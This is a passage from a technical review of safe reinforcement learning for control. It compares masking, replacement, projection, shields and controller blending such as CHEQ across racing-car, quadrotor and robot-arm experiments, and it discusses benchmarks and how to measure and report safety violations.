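Replacement achieved higher reward with four of the five algorithms and needed fewer corrections with all five. Some of the differences in reward are small compared with the variation between test episodes. Masking was the best option for TD3, at −0.16, and the worst for continuous PPO, at −0.43.

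The results of replacement by a controller depended more on the penalty. With discrete PPO and no penalty, the controller took over in 41% of steps and the reward was −0.34. A constant penalty for each correction reduced takeovers to 1% of steps and raised the reward to −0.19. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that a controller combined with a penalty is simple to build and among the best methods, although random replacement may do better where safe actions are easy to sample. They advise against projection unless the engineer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller, because projection is complex to implement and rounding errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution.

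The choice of record mattered most for PPO. On the pendulum, continuous PPO with projection scored −0.06 when it stored proposed actions and −1.14 when it stored executed ones. Soft actor-critic with random replacement on the quadrotor scored between −0.16 and −0.15 with all four records.

Both tasks reward the learner for staying near a resting point in the middle of the safe set, so safe behavior also performs well. A random safe action therefore reduces performance only a little in these tasks. It could reduce a racing car's performance much more, because the fastest line often runs close to the edge of the track.

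### What later comparisons change

The advice to prefer replacement is still influential. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, cites the benchmark for it. But the benchmark tested only masks limited to centred boxes, and better masks change the result. Stolz and colleagues compared three newer masks with random replacement, using PPO on four tasks. Masking and replacement performed about equally on two quadrotor tasks. On a task where a point must get round an obstacle to reach a goal, the best mask scored 19 and replacement scored −60.

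The gap was largest on a simulated two-legged walker with a limit on the total power of its motors, where the ray mask scored 1,942 and replacement 235. More than 92% of the walker's possible actions exceed that limit, so random replacement probably swapped most of the learner's early choices for random ones. The ray mask took only slightly more computing time than replacement. Masking therefore looks like the better choice for PPO when the safe set is convex and fast enough to compute. Stolz and colleagues did not test off-policy algorithms.

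Markgraf and colleagues compared two projection designs on four tasks. In the first, projection is part of the environment, and the critic learns the value of proposed actions. In the second, projection is the last layer of the policy, and the critic learns the value of executed actions. They proved that the two designs give identical updates for A2C, an on-policy algorithm. With TD3, several runs of the second design failed to converge. Moving an unsafe proposal slightly towards or away from the safe set does not change the projected action, so the learner gets no gradient in that direction. After they added a term that discouraged corrections, the second design matched or outperformed the first, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

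Their results mostly support the advice to use a penalty. The penalty improved A2C's performance on three tasks but slightly reduced it on a navigation task where the best route passes close to obstacles.

In theory, a penalty should not be necessary. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) considers a perfect filter, which, like a shield with minimal interference, intervenes only when an action would leave the winning region. The paper proves that the best policy a learner can find with this filter gets as much reward as the best safe policy, provided the filter stays on after training. The barrier function in the wall example is not perfect in this sense, because it forbids accelerating at 3 m/s² even though the car could still stop. In *FAITH* (2026), PPO likewise trains on proposed actions without a penalty.

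The theorem describes the best policy in the filtered environment, but a learner may not find that policy. In Kushwaha and Biron's experiments, aliasing left the critic flat and stalled 4 of 10 training runs. Penalising corrections fixed this, but training the critic on executed actions did not. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes an alternative, a term in the policy's training objective that pulls proposals towards the filtered actions. Markgraf and colleagues point out that such a term can move proposals only to the edge of the safe set and ignores the later consequences of an unsafe proposal. On the navigation task, where the best actions lie at the edge anyway, it still worked better than their own alternative, a second critic that estimates future penalties.

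The size of the penalty also affects how much the learner depends on the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250. With a penalty weight of 1, the policy scored 214 with the filter and 31 without it. With a weight of 10, it scored 211 in both cases, but it still broke constraints when the filter was off.

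## Choosing test tasks and measuring safety

How safe a method appears depends on the task and on what the researchers measure. The quadrotor policy earned a reward of 211 both with and without its filter, but it still broke constraints without it. Anyone who measured only reward would have missed those violations.

### The racing simulation used for CHEQ

The simulated car follows a *single-track model*, which merges each axle's two wheels into one. It calculates the car's sideways motion and rotation from the forces on the tyres, so the car can slide. Those forces come from a Dugoff tyre model, in which braking and cornering share each tyre's grip.

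Because the learner sets throttle and brake separately, it can press both at once, which the baseline controller never does. The engine drives only the front wheels, so pressing both weakens the braking at the front and leaves the rear wheels to do a larger share of it.

The learner observes 20 centre-line points about 3 metres apart, so it sees about 60 metres ahead. Braking from 28 to 8 m/s at 8 m/s² takes $(28^2 - 8^2)/16 = 45$ m, so the learner can see far enough to brake before a bend. It can therefore beat the late-braking controller by a wide margin, but only by driving near the limit of grip.

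Unlike leaving the track, touching the boundary does not end the run, and Cramer and colleagues do not count it as a failure.

### What the racing reward teaches

One step at 20 m/s earns 0.2, which repays one step of contact with the boundary if the collision term is 1. But the car would have earned that 0.2 without touching anything, so a touch pays only if it makes the car faster than it would otherwise have been. Ignoring discounting, $k$ steps of contact are worthwhile if they make the car faster by $\Delta v$ for $n$ steps and

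$$0.01\, n\, \Delta v > 0.2\, k.$$

A one-step scrape that lets the car leave a bend 2 m/s faster breaks even after ten steps.

Leaving the track reduces the reward far more than a touch does. A car at a steady 20 m/s loses its whole discounted future reward of 20, as much as it would lose from 100 touches. It also incurs a failure penalty, whose size Cramer and colleagues do not state.

With this reward, the learner therefore learns to stay on the track, but also to scrape the boundary wherever that gains enough speed. This can damage the car if the boundary is a concrete wall rather than a painted line. A car that scraped the wall on every lap could still have a high return and no failures, so anyone who cares about contact should count it separately.

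### What other tasks can show

F1TENTH lets researchers test an algorithm in a simulator and then on a physical scale-model car. Evans, Jordaan and Engelbrecht (2023), in *Safe reinforcement learning for high-speed autonomous racing*, used the simulator with scaled-down versions of four Formula 1 tracks. Their shield checks whether each action leads to a state listed in a precomputed table of safe states, with the car driving at up to 6 m/s.

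Two of their tests would suit any shield. In one, a planner that chose speeds and steering angles at random drove 50 laps. The shield intervened in about three quarters of the steps, and the car never crashed. In the other, they added noise to the position the shield received. Almost every lap still succeeded when the noise had a standard deviation of 20 cm, but at 60 cm most laps ended in a crash. The second test matters because a shield's guarantee usually assumes the position is correct.

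The Learn-to-Race competition uses a more detailed simulator and gives the agent only camera images and its own speed. In the final round of 2022, each agent had one hour to practise on a track it had never seen and then drove three laps. Safety infractions during practice counted against its score.

*Learn 2 Rage* (Mares, Podgorski and Reid, 2024) describes the winning entry. The team first tried soft actor-critic, which never completed a lap without an infraction. They won with a rule-based controller and a neural network that located the road in the image. They used the practice hour to retrain that network while the car drove cautiously. An hour gives about 23,000 steps at the 6.4 frames per second they recorded in the evaluation, compared with 1.5 million in the CHEQ experiments. With so little data, Learn-to-Race is a good test of whether learning is worthwhile at all, but a poor way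 to rank exploration methods if every learner fails.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) measures safety separately from reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) describes its three simulated robots, which move to goals, press buttons or push a box. The simulator returns a cost of 1 at every step with an unsafe interaction, such as entering a hazard or touching a fragile vase. Nine of the 27 tasks have no costs, so researchers can first check that an algorithm learns the task without them. The layout changes at random in every episode so that the robot cannot memorise a safe route.

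Safety Gym relies on a physics interface that has not been updated since 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite without that interface and added a racing car, a four-legged Ant, speed limits, more realistic camera images and tasks with several learners. Both suites are suited to testing methods that work within a cost budget. Neither includes a baseline controller, so researchers who test handovers have to add their own, and their results depend partly on that controller.

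For predictive filters, safe-control-gym is a better choice because it supplies the equations of motion for a cart-pole and a quadrotor. Ji and colleagues note that it can also disturb a robot's inputs, state and inertia. Google's Real-World RL suite adds delays, sensor noise, changing physical parameters and safety constraints to simulated control tasks. Tests on it can show which of these problems makes a method fail when it works in a clean simulator.

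Safety-Gymnasium is still the standard choice. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, call it the most widely used benchmark for safe continuous control. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) both use its tasks. F1TENTH is also still used, for example in *RLPP*'s 2025 experiments on a real car. Tomilin and colleagues list safe-control-gym among the popular benchmarks but leave out the Real-World RL suite and Learn-to-Race. This omission is only weak evidence that researchers have abandoned these two, since the list also leaves out F1TENTH.

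### What to report

Six measurements cover most of what a reader needs in order to compare two methods.

| Measurement | Definition |
|---|---|
| Total violations in training | All violations from the first random step onwards |
| Violations per step | That total divided by the number of steps in the environment |
| Return | Average sum of rewards per episode for the final policy |
| Steps to match the controller | Steps until the learner's average return reaches the controller's and stays there |
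| Share of steps under intervention | Steps in which a controller or shield changed the action; for blending, the average of $1-\lambda$ |
| Violations after training | Violations in test runs, with the protection on and with it off |

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's return, its cost per episode, and the *cost rate*, which is the average cost per step over all of training. If $\rho$ is the cost rate and $T$ is the average episode length, training episodes stayed within the cost limit $d$ on average if $\rho T \le d$. With 1,000-step episodes and the usual Safety-Gymnasium limit of 25, the cost rate can be at most 0.025.

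*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* ranks any algorithm that exceeds the cost limit below every algorithm that respects it, regardless of return. Averaged over 18 tasks, Constrained Policy Optimization earned 78% of the return of ordinary PPO, and its excess over the limit was 59% of PPO's. A version of PPO with a penalty that adapts to the measured cost earned only 24% of ordinary PPO's return, but its excess was 3% of ordinary PPO's. The adaptive-penalty version ranks higher because its excess is close to zero.

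The cost rate can fall just because training continues. A learner with 1,000 violations in its first 100,000 steps and none afterwards has a rate of 1% at 100,000 steps and 0.1% at a million, although its total number of violations is the same. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for runs of very different lengths. They also point out that a learner whose cost fluctuates widely can have the same rate as one whose cost is steady. Plotting cumulative violations against steps avoids both problems.

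For training on hardware, the most useful measure may be the number of violations before the learner matches the controller, because an engineer could stop there without losing performance. However, this number depends on the controller. The racing controller's target speed never exceeds 8 m/s, so its reward is at most about 0.08 per step, and a learner that drives fairly poorly can match it.

### Counting only the first violation

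In the racing task, leaving the track ends the episode, so each episode contains at most one failure. If researchers report failures per episode, a car that always crashes after 50 steps and one that always crashes after 900 both score 100%, even though the first crashes 18 times as often per step.

Safety Gym's episodes continue after a violation, so recording only whether an episode contained one doesn't show how unsafe the episode was. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) report both the share of episodes completed without a violation and the average cost per episode for a wheeled robot that pushes a box. Their algorithm completed 71% of episodes without a violation, with an average cost of 14, while an older algorithm, FOCOPS, completed 72%, with an average cost of 35. The average cost of an episode with a violation was therefore about 48 for their algorithm and 125 for FOCOPS.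 *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) separately reports the share of training episodes that exceed the cost limit and the average excess in those episodes.

### Testing with the controller still active

Cramer and colleagues test their learner every 20 episodes. During these tests the learner does not explore, but the controller stays active, with its weight calculated as in training. This is the right test for a car that will keep its controller, but it does not show whether the learner could drive alone.

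Separate test runs also don't measure safety during training, when the learner takes exploratory actions as well. Ray and colleagues recommend that any measure of safe exploration include everything the agent did in training, rather than rely on test runs.

Evans and colleagues' car never crashed while the shield was on, so they measured progress by counting the shield's interventions instead of crashes. On the Austrian track, the shield intervened about 50 times per 100 steps during the first 3,000 steps, and later only about 5 times per 100. A falling count does not prove that the learner drives well, since a car that drives very slowly also needs few corrections. For the final test, they removed the shield, which shows what the learner can do on its own.

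### Average cost under a rule that allows no violation

A cost limit of 25 makes sense for wear or energy use, but not for collisions with people. When Wagner and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach goals among hazards, their algorithm's average cost was 18, well within that limit. But only 68% of its episodes were free of violations, and the rest had an average cost of about 56. Reporting only the average would hide the fact that the policy broke a no-contact rule in almost a third of episodes.

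Wagner and colleagues set the cost limit to zero for every algorithm they compared. When they raised it to 15 for the older algorithms, those became much less safe on the easier tasks and earned hardly any more reward. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Safety Gymnasium is designed around budgets for expected total cost. A shield that forbids every violation will often earn less reward there than a method that uses its budget. A fair comparison gives both methods the same limit, or at least reports the share of violation-free episodes alongside the average cost.

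A learner can also keep its cost low by doing very little. In the same goal task, Constrained Policy Optimization kept 86% of episodes free of violations, but its average reward was negative. Wagner and colleagues therefore also report a *safe reward*, the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulated driving. On hard roads, a new method cut the share of catastrophic episodes from 31.6% to 19.4%. But the car had zero cost and a return below 20 in 28.6% of the new method's episodes, compared with 5.2% of the standard method's. Some of the improvement may therefore come from cars that hardly moved.

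### Compute, tuning and luck

The *update-to-data ratio* is the number of training updates per step in the environment. Cramer and colleagues ran CHEQ with ratios of 1 and 20. With five critics, a ratio of 20 means 100 critic updates per step, while ordinary soft actor-critic makes 2. If CHEQ with a ratio of 20 crashes less than ordinary soft actor-critic, plotting crashes against environment steps cannot show whether the controller or the extra computation made the difference. Cramer and colleagues therefore also trained a learner with five critics and a ratio of 20 but no controller, and compared CHEQ at a ratio of 1 with the methods based on soft actor-critic. On a real car, the computer also has to fit the extra updates between steps or run them while the car is parked.

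Tuning can also cause safety violations that are easy to overlook. On hardware, the total number of violations should include any crashes in trial runs, such as the run used to set CHEQ's thresholds, and any violations from training the baseline controller.

Tuning can reverse the ranking of algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues changed one general setting of PPO, the limit on how far each update may move the policy. This raised the reward of three safe algorithms on a pushing task from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS.

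Random seeds affect results more than many comparisons account for. When Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm with different seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the final score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than twenty because the first runs happened to score similarly. CRAX makes it practical to run many seeds because it simulates on a graphics processor and reaches 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues ran their full set of experiments in two weeks and estimate that Safety-Gymnasium would have needed close to a year.

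Researchers who train on a real robot usually can't do more than a few runs, and violations after training may be too rare for a short test to detect. Even after 100 test runs without a violation, the true failure rate could be 3.6%.

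## Crashes and learning speed on cars and robots

In the racing task, Cramer and colleagues trained the faster of CHEQ's two variants on one track with ten random seeds. It left the track fewer than 20 times on average in 1.5 million training steps.

### Separating the controller from the extra updates

The faster variant combines a baseline controller with 20 training updates per step. REDQ, an existing algorithm, has the extra critics and updates but no controller, so comparing the two helps separate the controller's effect from that of the other changes.

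| Learner | Controller | Critics | Updates per step | Failures in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | None | 2 | 1 | Frequent throughout |
| REDQ | None | 5 | 20 | Far fewer than soft actor-critic |
| CHEQ, slower variant | Adaptive weight | 5 | 1 | Far fewer than soft actor-critic |
| CHEQ, faster variant | Adaptive weight | 5 | 20 | Fewer than 20 on average |
| Soft actor-critic with a controller | Fixed weight of 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Somewhat fewer than slower CHEQ |

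REDQ's result shows that a learner can avoid many crashes just by learning more from each one. With 20 updates per step, the penalty for a crash in a bend can lower the estimated returns for the approach before the car has driven into that bend many more times. REDQ's extra critics make this possible, because a learner with only two tends to overestimate returns when it updates so often.

Comparing REDQ with the faster variant of CHEQ shows the controller's effect most clearly, because both have the same number of critics and updates. CHEQ failed less often and drove well from early in training. Comparing soft actor-critic with the slower variant of CHEQ shows the effect less clearly, because the slower variant has three extra critics as well as a controller.

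The slower variant learned about as fast as CORE and Bayesian Controller Fusion and drove about as well, with considerably fewer failures. Tuning explains part of that gap, because the settings chosen for the two older methods gave the controller little influence. Across all the settings tried, including versions in which the learner could observe the weight, CHEQ still combined the highest return with the fewest failures.

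The fixed weight of 0.5 had fewer failures than the slower variant but a much lower return. Under the controller's formulas, the controller brakes fully at 20 m/s when the target is 8 m/s, so even if the learner applies full throttle, the car receives half throttle and half brake. Some of the fixed weight's safety therefore probably comes from driving slowly, which an engineer could also achieve with a speed limit.

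### A shield on a physical car

Evans and colleagues trained a learner from scratch on a real F1TENTH car, and the car never crashed. Their shield switches to pure pursuit whenever the learner's steering angle would take the car out of the precomputed set of safe states, called the *viability kernel*. The kernel's grid for this car had 2.5 cm squares and 41 headings.

The car drove two laps at a constant 2 m/s, which took about 800 steps, or 80 seconds of driving at ten steps per second. The session took about ten minutes because the car stopped after every 20 steps to update its networks. At first the learner rarely chose a safe angle, but after about 400 steps it needed much less correction.

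Evans and colleagues then removed the shield and compared the learner with one that had trained for 30,000 steps in a simulator. On the training track, the car-trained learner took 32.5 seconds per lap and the simulator-trained one took 35.5. Both drove at the same constant speed, and the simulator-trained learner was slower mainly because it swerved from side to side, covering 65.7 m per lap against the other's 61.6 m. The result is good evidence that training on the car produced smoother steering, but not that the learner could drive near the limit of grip.

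The shield also gave the learner more frequent feedback. Each intervention ended an episode with a penalty of 1, and there was no other reward. The car then drove on and a new episode began, so a single lap could contain many episodes. A conventional learner gets a comparable signal only when it crashes. In simulation, the shielded learner's reward levelled off after about 4,000 steps, compared with about 20,000 for the conventional learner. This comparison does not separate the effect of the shield's protection from that of the more frequent feedback.

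### The same shield at higher speed

At a constant low speed, the shield only has to keep the car away from the walls. Above that, it also has to keep the tyres from sliding. In their simulated experiments at up to 6 m/s, Evans and colleagues allowed only combinations of speed $v$ and steering angle $\delta$ that satisfy

$$\frac{v^2}{L}\tan|\delta| < b\,g,$$

where $L$ is the distance between the axles, $b$ the coefficient of friction and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. With their values of 0.33 m for $L$ and 0.523 for $b$, a car at 2 m/s may use the full steering angle of 0.4 rad, or 23 degrees. At 6 m/s it may steer by only 0.047 rad, less than 3 degrees.

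Adding speed and steering to the state made the kernel much larger. The four test tracks each had 225 to 559 million states, about 44% of them safe. A table of that size takes up 200 to 600 megabytes, which is practical for a known track.

The shielded learners trained for 10,000 steps and the conventional ones for 50,000. When the shield was removed, the learners trained with it were slower on every track but completed more laps. On the scaled-down Monaco circuit they finished every test lap, while the conventional learners finished 45%. The conventional learners drove at nearly the top speed of 5 m/s almost everywhere. The learners trained with the shield slowed for corners, but they mostly stayed between 3 and 4 m/s even where the track allowed more.

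Some of that caution probably came from the shield. When Evans and colleagues put it on a pure pursuit planner that followed an optimal racing line, the car took corners more slowly than necessary. They suspect this happened because the kernel assumed that the car kept each command for 0.2 seconds, although it could choose a new one every 0.1 seconds. A shorter time step would have needed a finer grid and a table too large to compute. After every intervention, the learner received a penalty and no further reward for that episode. This encouraged it to stay well below the shield's limit, and it continued to do so after the shield was removed.

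### Correcting a controller that is already fast

A learner on a real car can also start from a controller that races well. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) added a learned correction to three controllers on an F1TENTH car, with no training in simulation. The best of the three was a version of pure pursuit with a lookup table for tyre behaviour. The correction cut its fastest lap on one test track from 10.41 to 9.26 seconds, or about 11%. On a second track, where a new learner trained from scratch, the reduction was 11.5%, and on slippery tyres it was 5.4%.

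Each training run lasted one battery charge, between 20 and 33 minutes. The corrected version of the best controller became faster than the original within 10 minutes. A learner that chose the whole command needed three charges, or 82 minutes of driving, to reach a best lap of 9.65 seconds. That lap was also faster than the original controller's, so the controller was not essential for fast driving, but using it saved about an hour of training.

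The learner's correction can add up to 2 m/s to the controller's speed, subtract up to 0.5 m/s, and change the steering by up to 0.15 rad. A simple safety filter monitors the angle between the car and the racing line. If the angle exceeds a limit or the car crosses the track boundary, the learner receives a penalty and the controller takes over. The controller brings the car back to within 10 cm of the line, and the learner resumes a second later. This limit increases after each clean lap and decreases after each boundary violation.

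Unlike the viability kernel, this filter does not guarantee that the car stays on the track, and Hildisch and colleagues aim to reduce violations during training in future work. The trained policies were also less reliable than the controller they improved. The original controller completed 20 laps without a violation in every setting, while the corrected versions committed up to five violations before completing 20 clean laps. Most of these were slightly clipped corners, which matter little in a time trial but would be serious beside a concrete wall. SOOPER, by contrast, kept its average cost within budget while it improved on its baseline policy on a real car.

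Part of the learning speed came from the training method. Ordinary soft actor-critic updates its estimates by looking one step ahead. Hildisch and colleagues extended this to three steps, so the effect of a failure spreads to earlier steps sooner. In simulated tests without a controller, this cut the time to the first clean lap from about 20 minutes to less than 10. They also lowered the stored rewards for the steps just before a failure, which made results more consistent between runs but did not clearly improve lap times.

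### Polishing with a robot arm

The polishing study by Cramer and colleagues tests the same ideas on a task where the danger is excessive force. A robot arm with seven joints had to follow a path over a curved, 3D-printed bridge while pressing with 5 newtons and moving at 5 cm per second. A tool removes material at a rate proportional to its force times its speed along the surface, so polishing evenly requires keeping both constant. The arm committed a violation if it exceeded 25 newtons or 50 cm per second, left a box around the workpiece, or tilted the tool too far.

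The baseline controller follows the path with fixed *stiffness*, which determines how strongly the arm pushes back when something displaces it. The best stiffness changes with the curve of the surface, and tuning it by hand for every point would be impractical. The learner therefore outputs both a movement and a stiffness, and CHEQ blends each with the corresponding output of the controller.

In simulation, CHEQ averaged 56 failures over ten runs, while soft actor-critic without safety limits had more than 6,000. The counts differ by a factor of about 100, not the three orders of magnitude that Cramer and colleagues report. They counted only the first violation in each episode. The unrestricted learner's episodes continued after a violation, so the reduction in total violations was larger, though they give no figure. CHEQ also polished slightly better than the unrestricted learner, and better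 than a fixed-stiffness controller that an optimisation program tuned over 500 episodes.

On the real arm, CHEQ trained for 250,000 steps in eight hours and failed five times. Its return passed the controller's after 6,500 steps. That count presumably starts after the warm-up, which consists of 15,000 random steps during which no network trains. Cramer and colleagues ran no other learner on the arm, so the experiment shows that CHEQ can train on hardware with few failures, but it doesn't show how many times another method would have failed.

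### Chattering and the low weight

The simulation had revealed a problem that would matter only on hardware. Early in training, the critics' disagreement changes sharply from one step to the next, and the blending weight changes with it. Suppose the controller sets a stiffness of 900 newtons per metre and the learner proposes 300. At a weight of 0.2, the arm's stiffness is

$$0.8 \times 900 + 0.2 \times 300 = 780,$$

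and at a weight of 0.8 it is 420. If the arm is 5 mm from its target position, it pushes with 3.9 newtons at one step and 2.1 at the next, although neither proposal has changed. The tool starts to chatter against the surface. The chatter makes the arm harder to control and adds noise to the force sensor, which gives the learner worse data.

Cramer and colleagues made the weight smoother by using ten critics instead of five and by averaging the critics' disagreement over ten time steps before calculating the weight. The averaging reduces safety, however, because the weight also reacts more slowly when the critics suddenly disagree.

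After eight hours, the learner's weight was still around 0.2, the minimum that Cramer and colleagues had set. They attribute this to thresholds chosen to increase the learner's share slowly. The upper threshold was 0.1, compared with 0.2 in simulation, but returns on hardware were also only about half as large because the episodes were shorter, so the threshold was no stricter relative to the return. Noisier measurements may have kept the critics in disagreement for longer.

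The low weight did not harm the polishing. After further training, the learner acted with a higher weight but polished no better. A small correction was enough for this task, even though the controller's stiffness had not been tuned. The hardware result is therefore evidence for the learner and controller together, and gives little evidence of how the learner would polish alone.

### Fewer crashes without a controller

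Changing what a learner maximises can also make it more cautious. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a small off-road car without a baseline controller. Their critics predict a distribution of returns instead of a single average. The learner maximises the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%.

Suppose that taking a slope fast earns a reward of 20 with probability 95% and nothing otherwise, because the car rolls over, while taking it slowly always earns 18. Driving fast has the higher average reward, 19, but its average over the worst 10% of cases is only 10, because half of those cases are rollovers. An ordinary learner drives fast because it maximizes the overall average, whereas RACER drives slowly because it maximizes the average over the worst cases.

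The same calculation makes the learner avoid unfamiliar actions. If four critics predict a return of 20 and a fifth predicts 0, the combined distribution gives the rollover a probability of 20%. The worst 10% then consists entirely of rollovers, so the value falls to 0, which is low enough to rule the action out. When critics disagree like this, CHEQ gives the controller more influence. RACER cannot do that, so it needs a cautious action to choose instead. A speed limit provides one by starting low and rising only as the critics predict with more certainty that higher speeds are safe.

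In simulation, Stachowicz and Levine counted rollovers over 250,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

| Learner | Rollovers on flat ground | Final speed on flat ground | Rollovers on bumpy ground | Final speed on bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 287 | 5.9 m/s | 363 | 4.2 m/s |
| RACER | 69 | 6.8 m/s | 100 | 4.6 m/s |
| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 6.9 m/s | 152 | 4.7 m/s |
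| RACER without the treatment of uncertainty | 122 | 6.1 m/s | 165 | 4.6 m/s |

Both reduced versions still maximise the average of the worst outcomes, and both had less than half as many rollovers as soft actor-critic, so most of the improvement seems to come from that objective. RACER also ended up faster. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that rare crashes distort an ordinary critic's estimates, and that a learner that crashes less can fit the rest of the task better, but they did not test this explanation separately. Speed fell sharply when the learner was so cautious that it considered only the worst 5% of outcomes or fewer.

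On a real one-tenth-scale car, RACER crashed twice during training and soft actor-critic crashed four times. These counts are too small to support much by themselves. Two of soft actor-critic's crashes happened above 2 m/s and neither of RACER's did, which is a more useful comparison. RACER's final lap was also faster, at 5.2 seconds compared with 5.9 for soft actor-critic.

The method still needs outside knowledge from the designer, namely that slow driving is safe. This is much easier to supply than a working controller, but slowing down does not make every machine safer. A drone that flies too slowly is no safer, and an aeroplane that does so stalls. Stachowicz and Levine did not aim to eliminate crashes, and they expect that doing so would take more knowledge of the task.

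### A racing line as guidance only

An engineer can show the learner a good route without building a controller to follow it. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with TraD-RL in *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*. They first calculated the line around the track with the least total curvature, and a speed for each point on it. They limited sideways acceleration to 12 m/s², which allows $\sqrt{12 \times 50} \approx 24$ m/s in a bend with a radius of 50 m. The learner observes the line and earns rewards for staying close to it, pointing along it and matching the speed, but isn't forced to follow it.

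Two soft constraints discourage sliding by limiting the car's rate of turn and its *sideslip angle*, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. In simulation on a Berlin street circuit, the learner averaged 43.5 m/s, while a predictive controller averaged 36.4 m/s. But the learner broke the sideslip limit more than twice as often as the controller. Without the constraints, the learner reached 50.5 m/s and broke the limit about twice as often as it did with them.

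Leng and colleagues state that the method reduces unsafe states but gives no guarantee for individual steps. They measured how much of each lap the car completed during training and did not count crashes. Their simulator assumed that tyre force keeps growing in proportion to slip, which is false near the limit of grip. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning speed than about safety.

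### When a restriction speeds learning and when it slows it

Safety limits alone can prevent learning. In the polishing simulation, Cramer and colleagues also trained soft actor-critic without a controller, under the same safety limits as CHEQ. Every violation ended the episode, and random movements soon caused one. The learner covered less than half of the path in its first 300,000 steps and never learned the task. CHEQ could train under these limits because the controller moved the tool along the path while the learner was still acting almost at random.

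Evans and colleagues' shield also ended an episode at every intervention, but the learner still trained quickly because pure pursuit kept the car moving. The next episode began further round the track, so the learner soon encountered every bend. A restriction is more likely to speed up learning if the machine continues with its task after the restriction stops a bad action.

Guidance can have this effect even when it doesn't control the learner's actions. When Leng and colleagues removed the racing line from the learner's observations and reward, its average speed in Berlin fell from 43.5 to 20 m/s. The constraints against sliding remained, but the learner had no information about a good route and mostly drove slowly.

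A restriction that helps at the beginning can hold the learner back later, so it matters when the restriction is removed. Leng and colleagues trained for 250,000 steps. For the first 200,000, they made the learner match the racing line's speeds, and then they rewarded it for going as fast as the car could. Switching at 200,000 steps worked best of the times they tried. When they switched earlier, the learner had not yet mastered the line, and when they switched later, it had too little time left to improve on it. CHEQ removes its restriction gradually, but that also takes training time. On the polishing robot, the return dropped whenever the learner's weight rose, and recovered only once the learner had learned to act with its new share.

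A lasting restriction reduces performance more when the best behaviour is further from what the restriction permits. The polishing arm lost little performance at a weight of 0.2, because good polishing needed only a small change to the controller's actions. In the racing task, the controller drives far more slowly than a good learner could, so a learner that has to share control equally with it cannot use most of the car's speed.

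## Driving on tracks the learner has never seen

Most experiments described so far tested learners on the track or task they had trained on. A car in ordinary use will also encounter unfamiliar bends, where what kept it safe in training may not work.

### CHEQ on ten new tracks

Cramer and colleagues trained ten models with each method, all on the same track, and then tested *zero-shot transfer* by driving every model on ten new tracks without further training. CHEQ's controller stayed active, so the CHEQ results are for the learner and controller together.

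The CHEQ variant with 1 update per step completed 97% of its 100 runs, and the variant with 20 updates completed 95%. The controller alone completed all of its runs but drove notably more slowly. The other methods, with and without a controller, frequently left the track.

CHEQ's advantage comes from its response to unfamiliar bends. Its five critics have learned from one track, so an unusual sequence of centre-line points lies outside their data. Each critic extrapolates differently, so their disagreement rises and the learner's share of control falls. On the new tracks, CHEQ gradually shifted control from the learner to the controller in difficult bends and returned it afterwards.

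In the runs that failed, the critics also disagreed and the controller took over, so misplaced confidence did not cause these failures. The controller could not keep the car on the track because the car was no longer in a recoverable state, and CHEQ has no model to check for that.

The timing of a handover can determine whether the car gets around a bend. Suppose the car approaches a bend with a radius of 20 m at 20 m/s, and full braking slows it by 8 m/s². If the controller takes over completely 30 m before the bend, its braking rule slows the car to about 8 m/s by the time it gets there. The bend then requires about 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which is easy. If the controller takes over 5 m before the bend, the car enters at almost 18 m/s and needs 16 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can supply.

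CHEQ also never hands full control to the baseline controller. The learner's share of each steering, throttle and brake command stays at 0.2 or above, even on a bend the learner has never seen.

### How much 100 runs can show

The number of failures is uncertain. Cramer and colleagues report three for the variant with 1 update. For the variant with 20 updates, they report five in the main text and two in the appendix, without explaining the difference.

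If the 100 runs were independent, five failures would give a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 11.3% for the failure rate, and three would give 0.6% to 8.5%. The intervals overlap so much that the test does not show which variant is safer.

However, the runs are not independent, because all ten models drove the same ten tracks. If five models failed in the same hairpin, the result is weak evidence about other tracks. In that case, one track in ten caused failures, and the 95% interval for the share of such tracks runs from 0.3% to 44.5%. If the five failures happened on five different tracks, half the tracks caused failures. Cramer and colleagues do not report how the failures were distributed.

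The same caution applies to the controller's 100% completion rate. The controller is not trained, so there is only one version to test, and its record is one result on each of ten tracks. A controller that fails on 26% of all tracks would complete ten randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate on new tracks is therefore about 26%. Lowering that bound below 5% would take 59 tracks without a failure. Either bound would apply only to tracks similar to those in the test.

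The evidence that CHEQ transfers better than the other methods is stronger than the evidence for any particular failure rate, because all the methods were tested on the same tracks.

### Whether the learned policy transfers

A failure on a new track can come from the learner, the controller or the shield, so an engineer has to check each separately.

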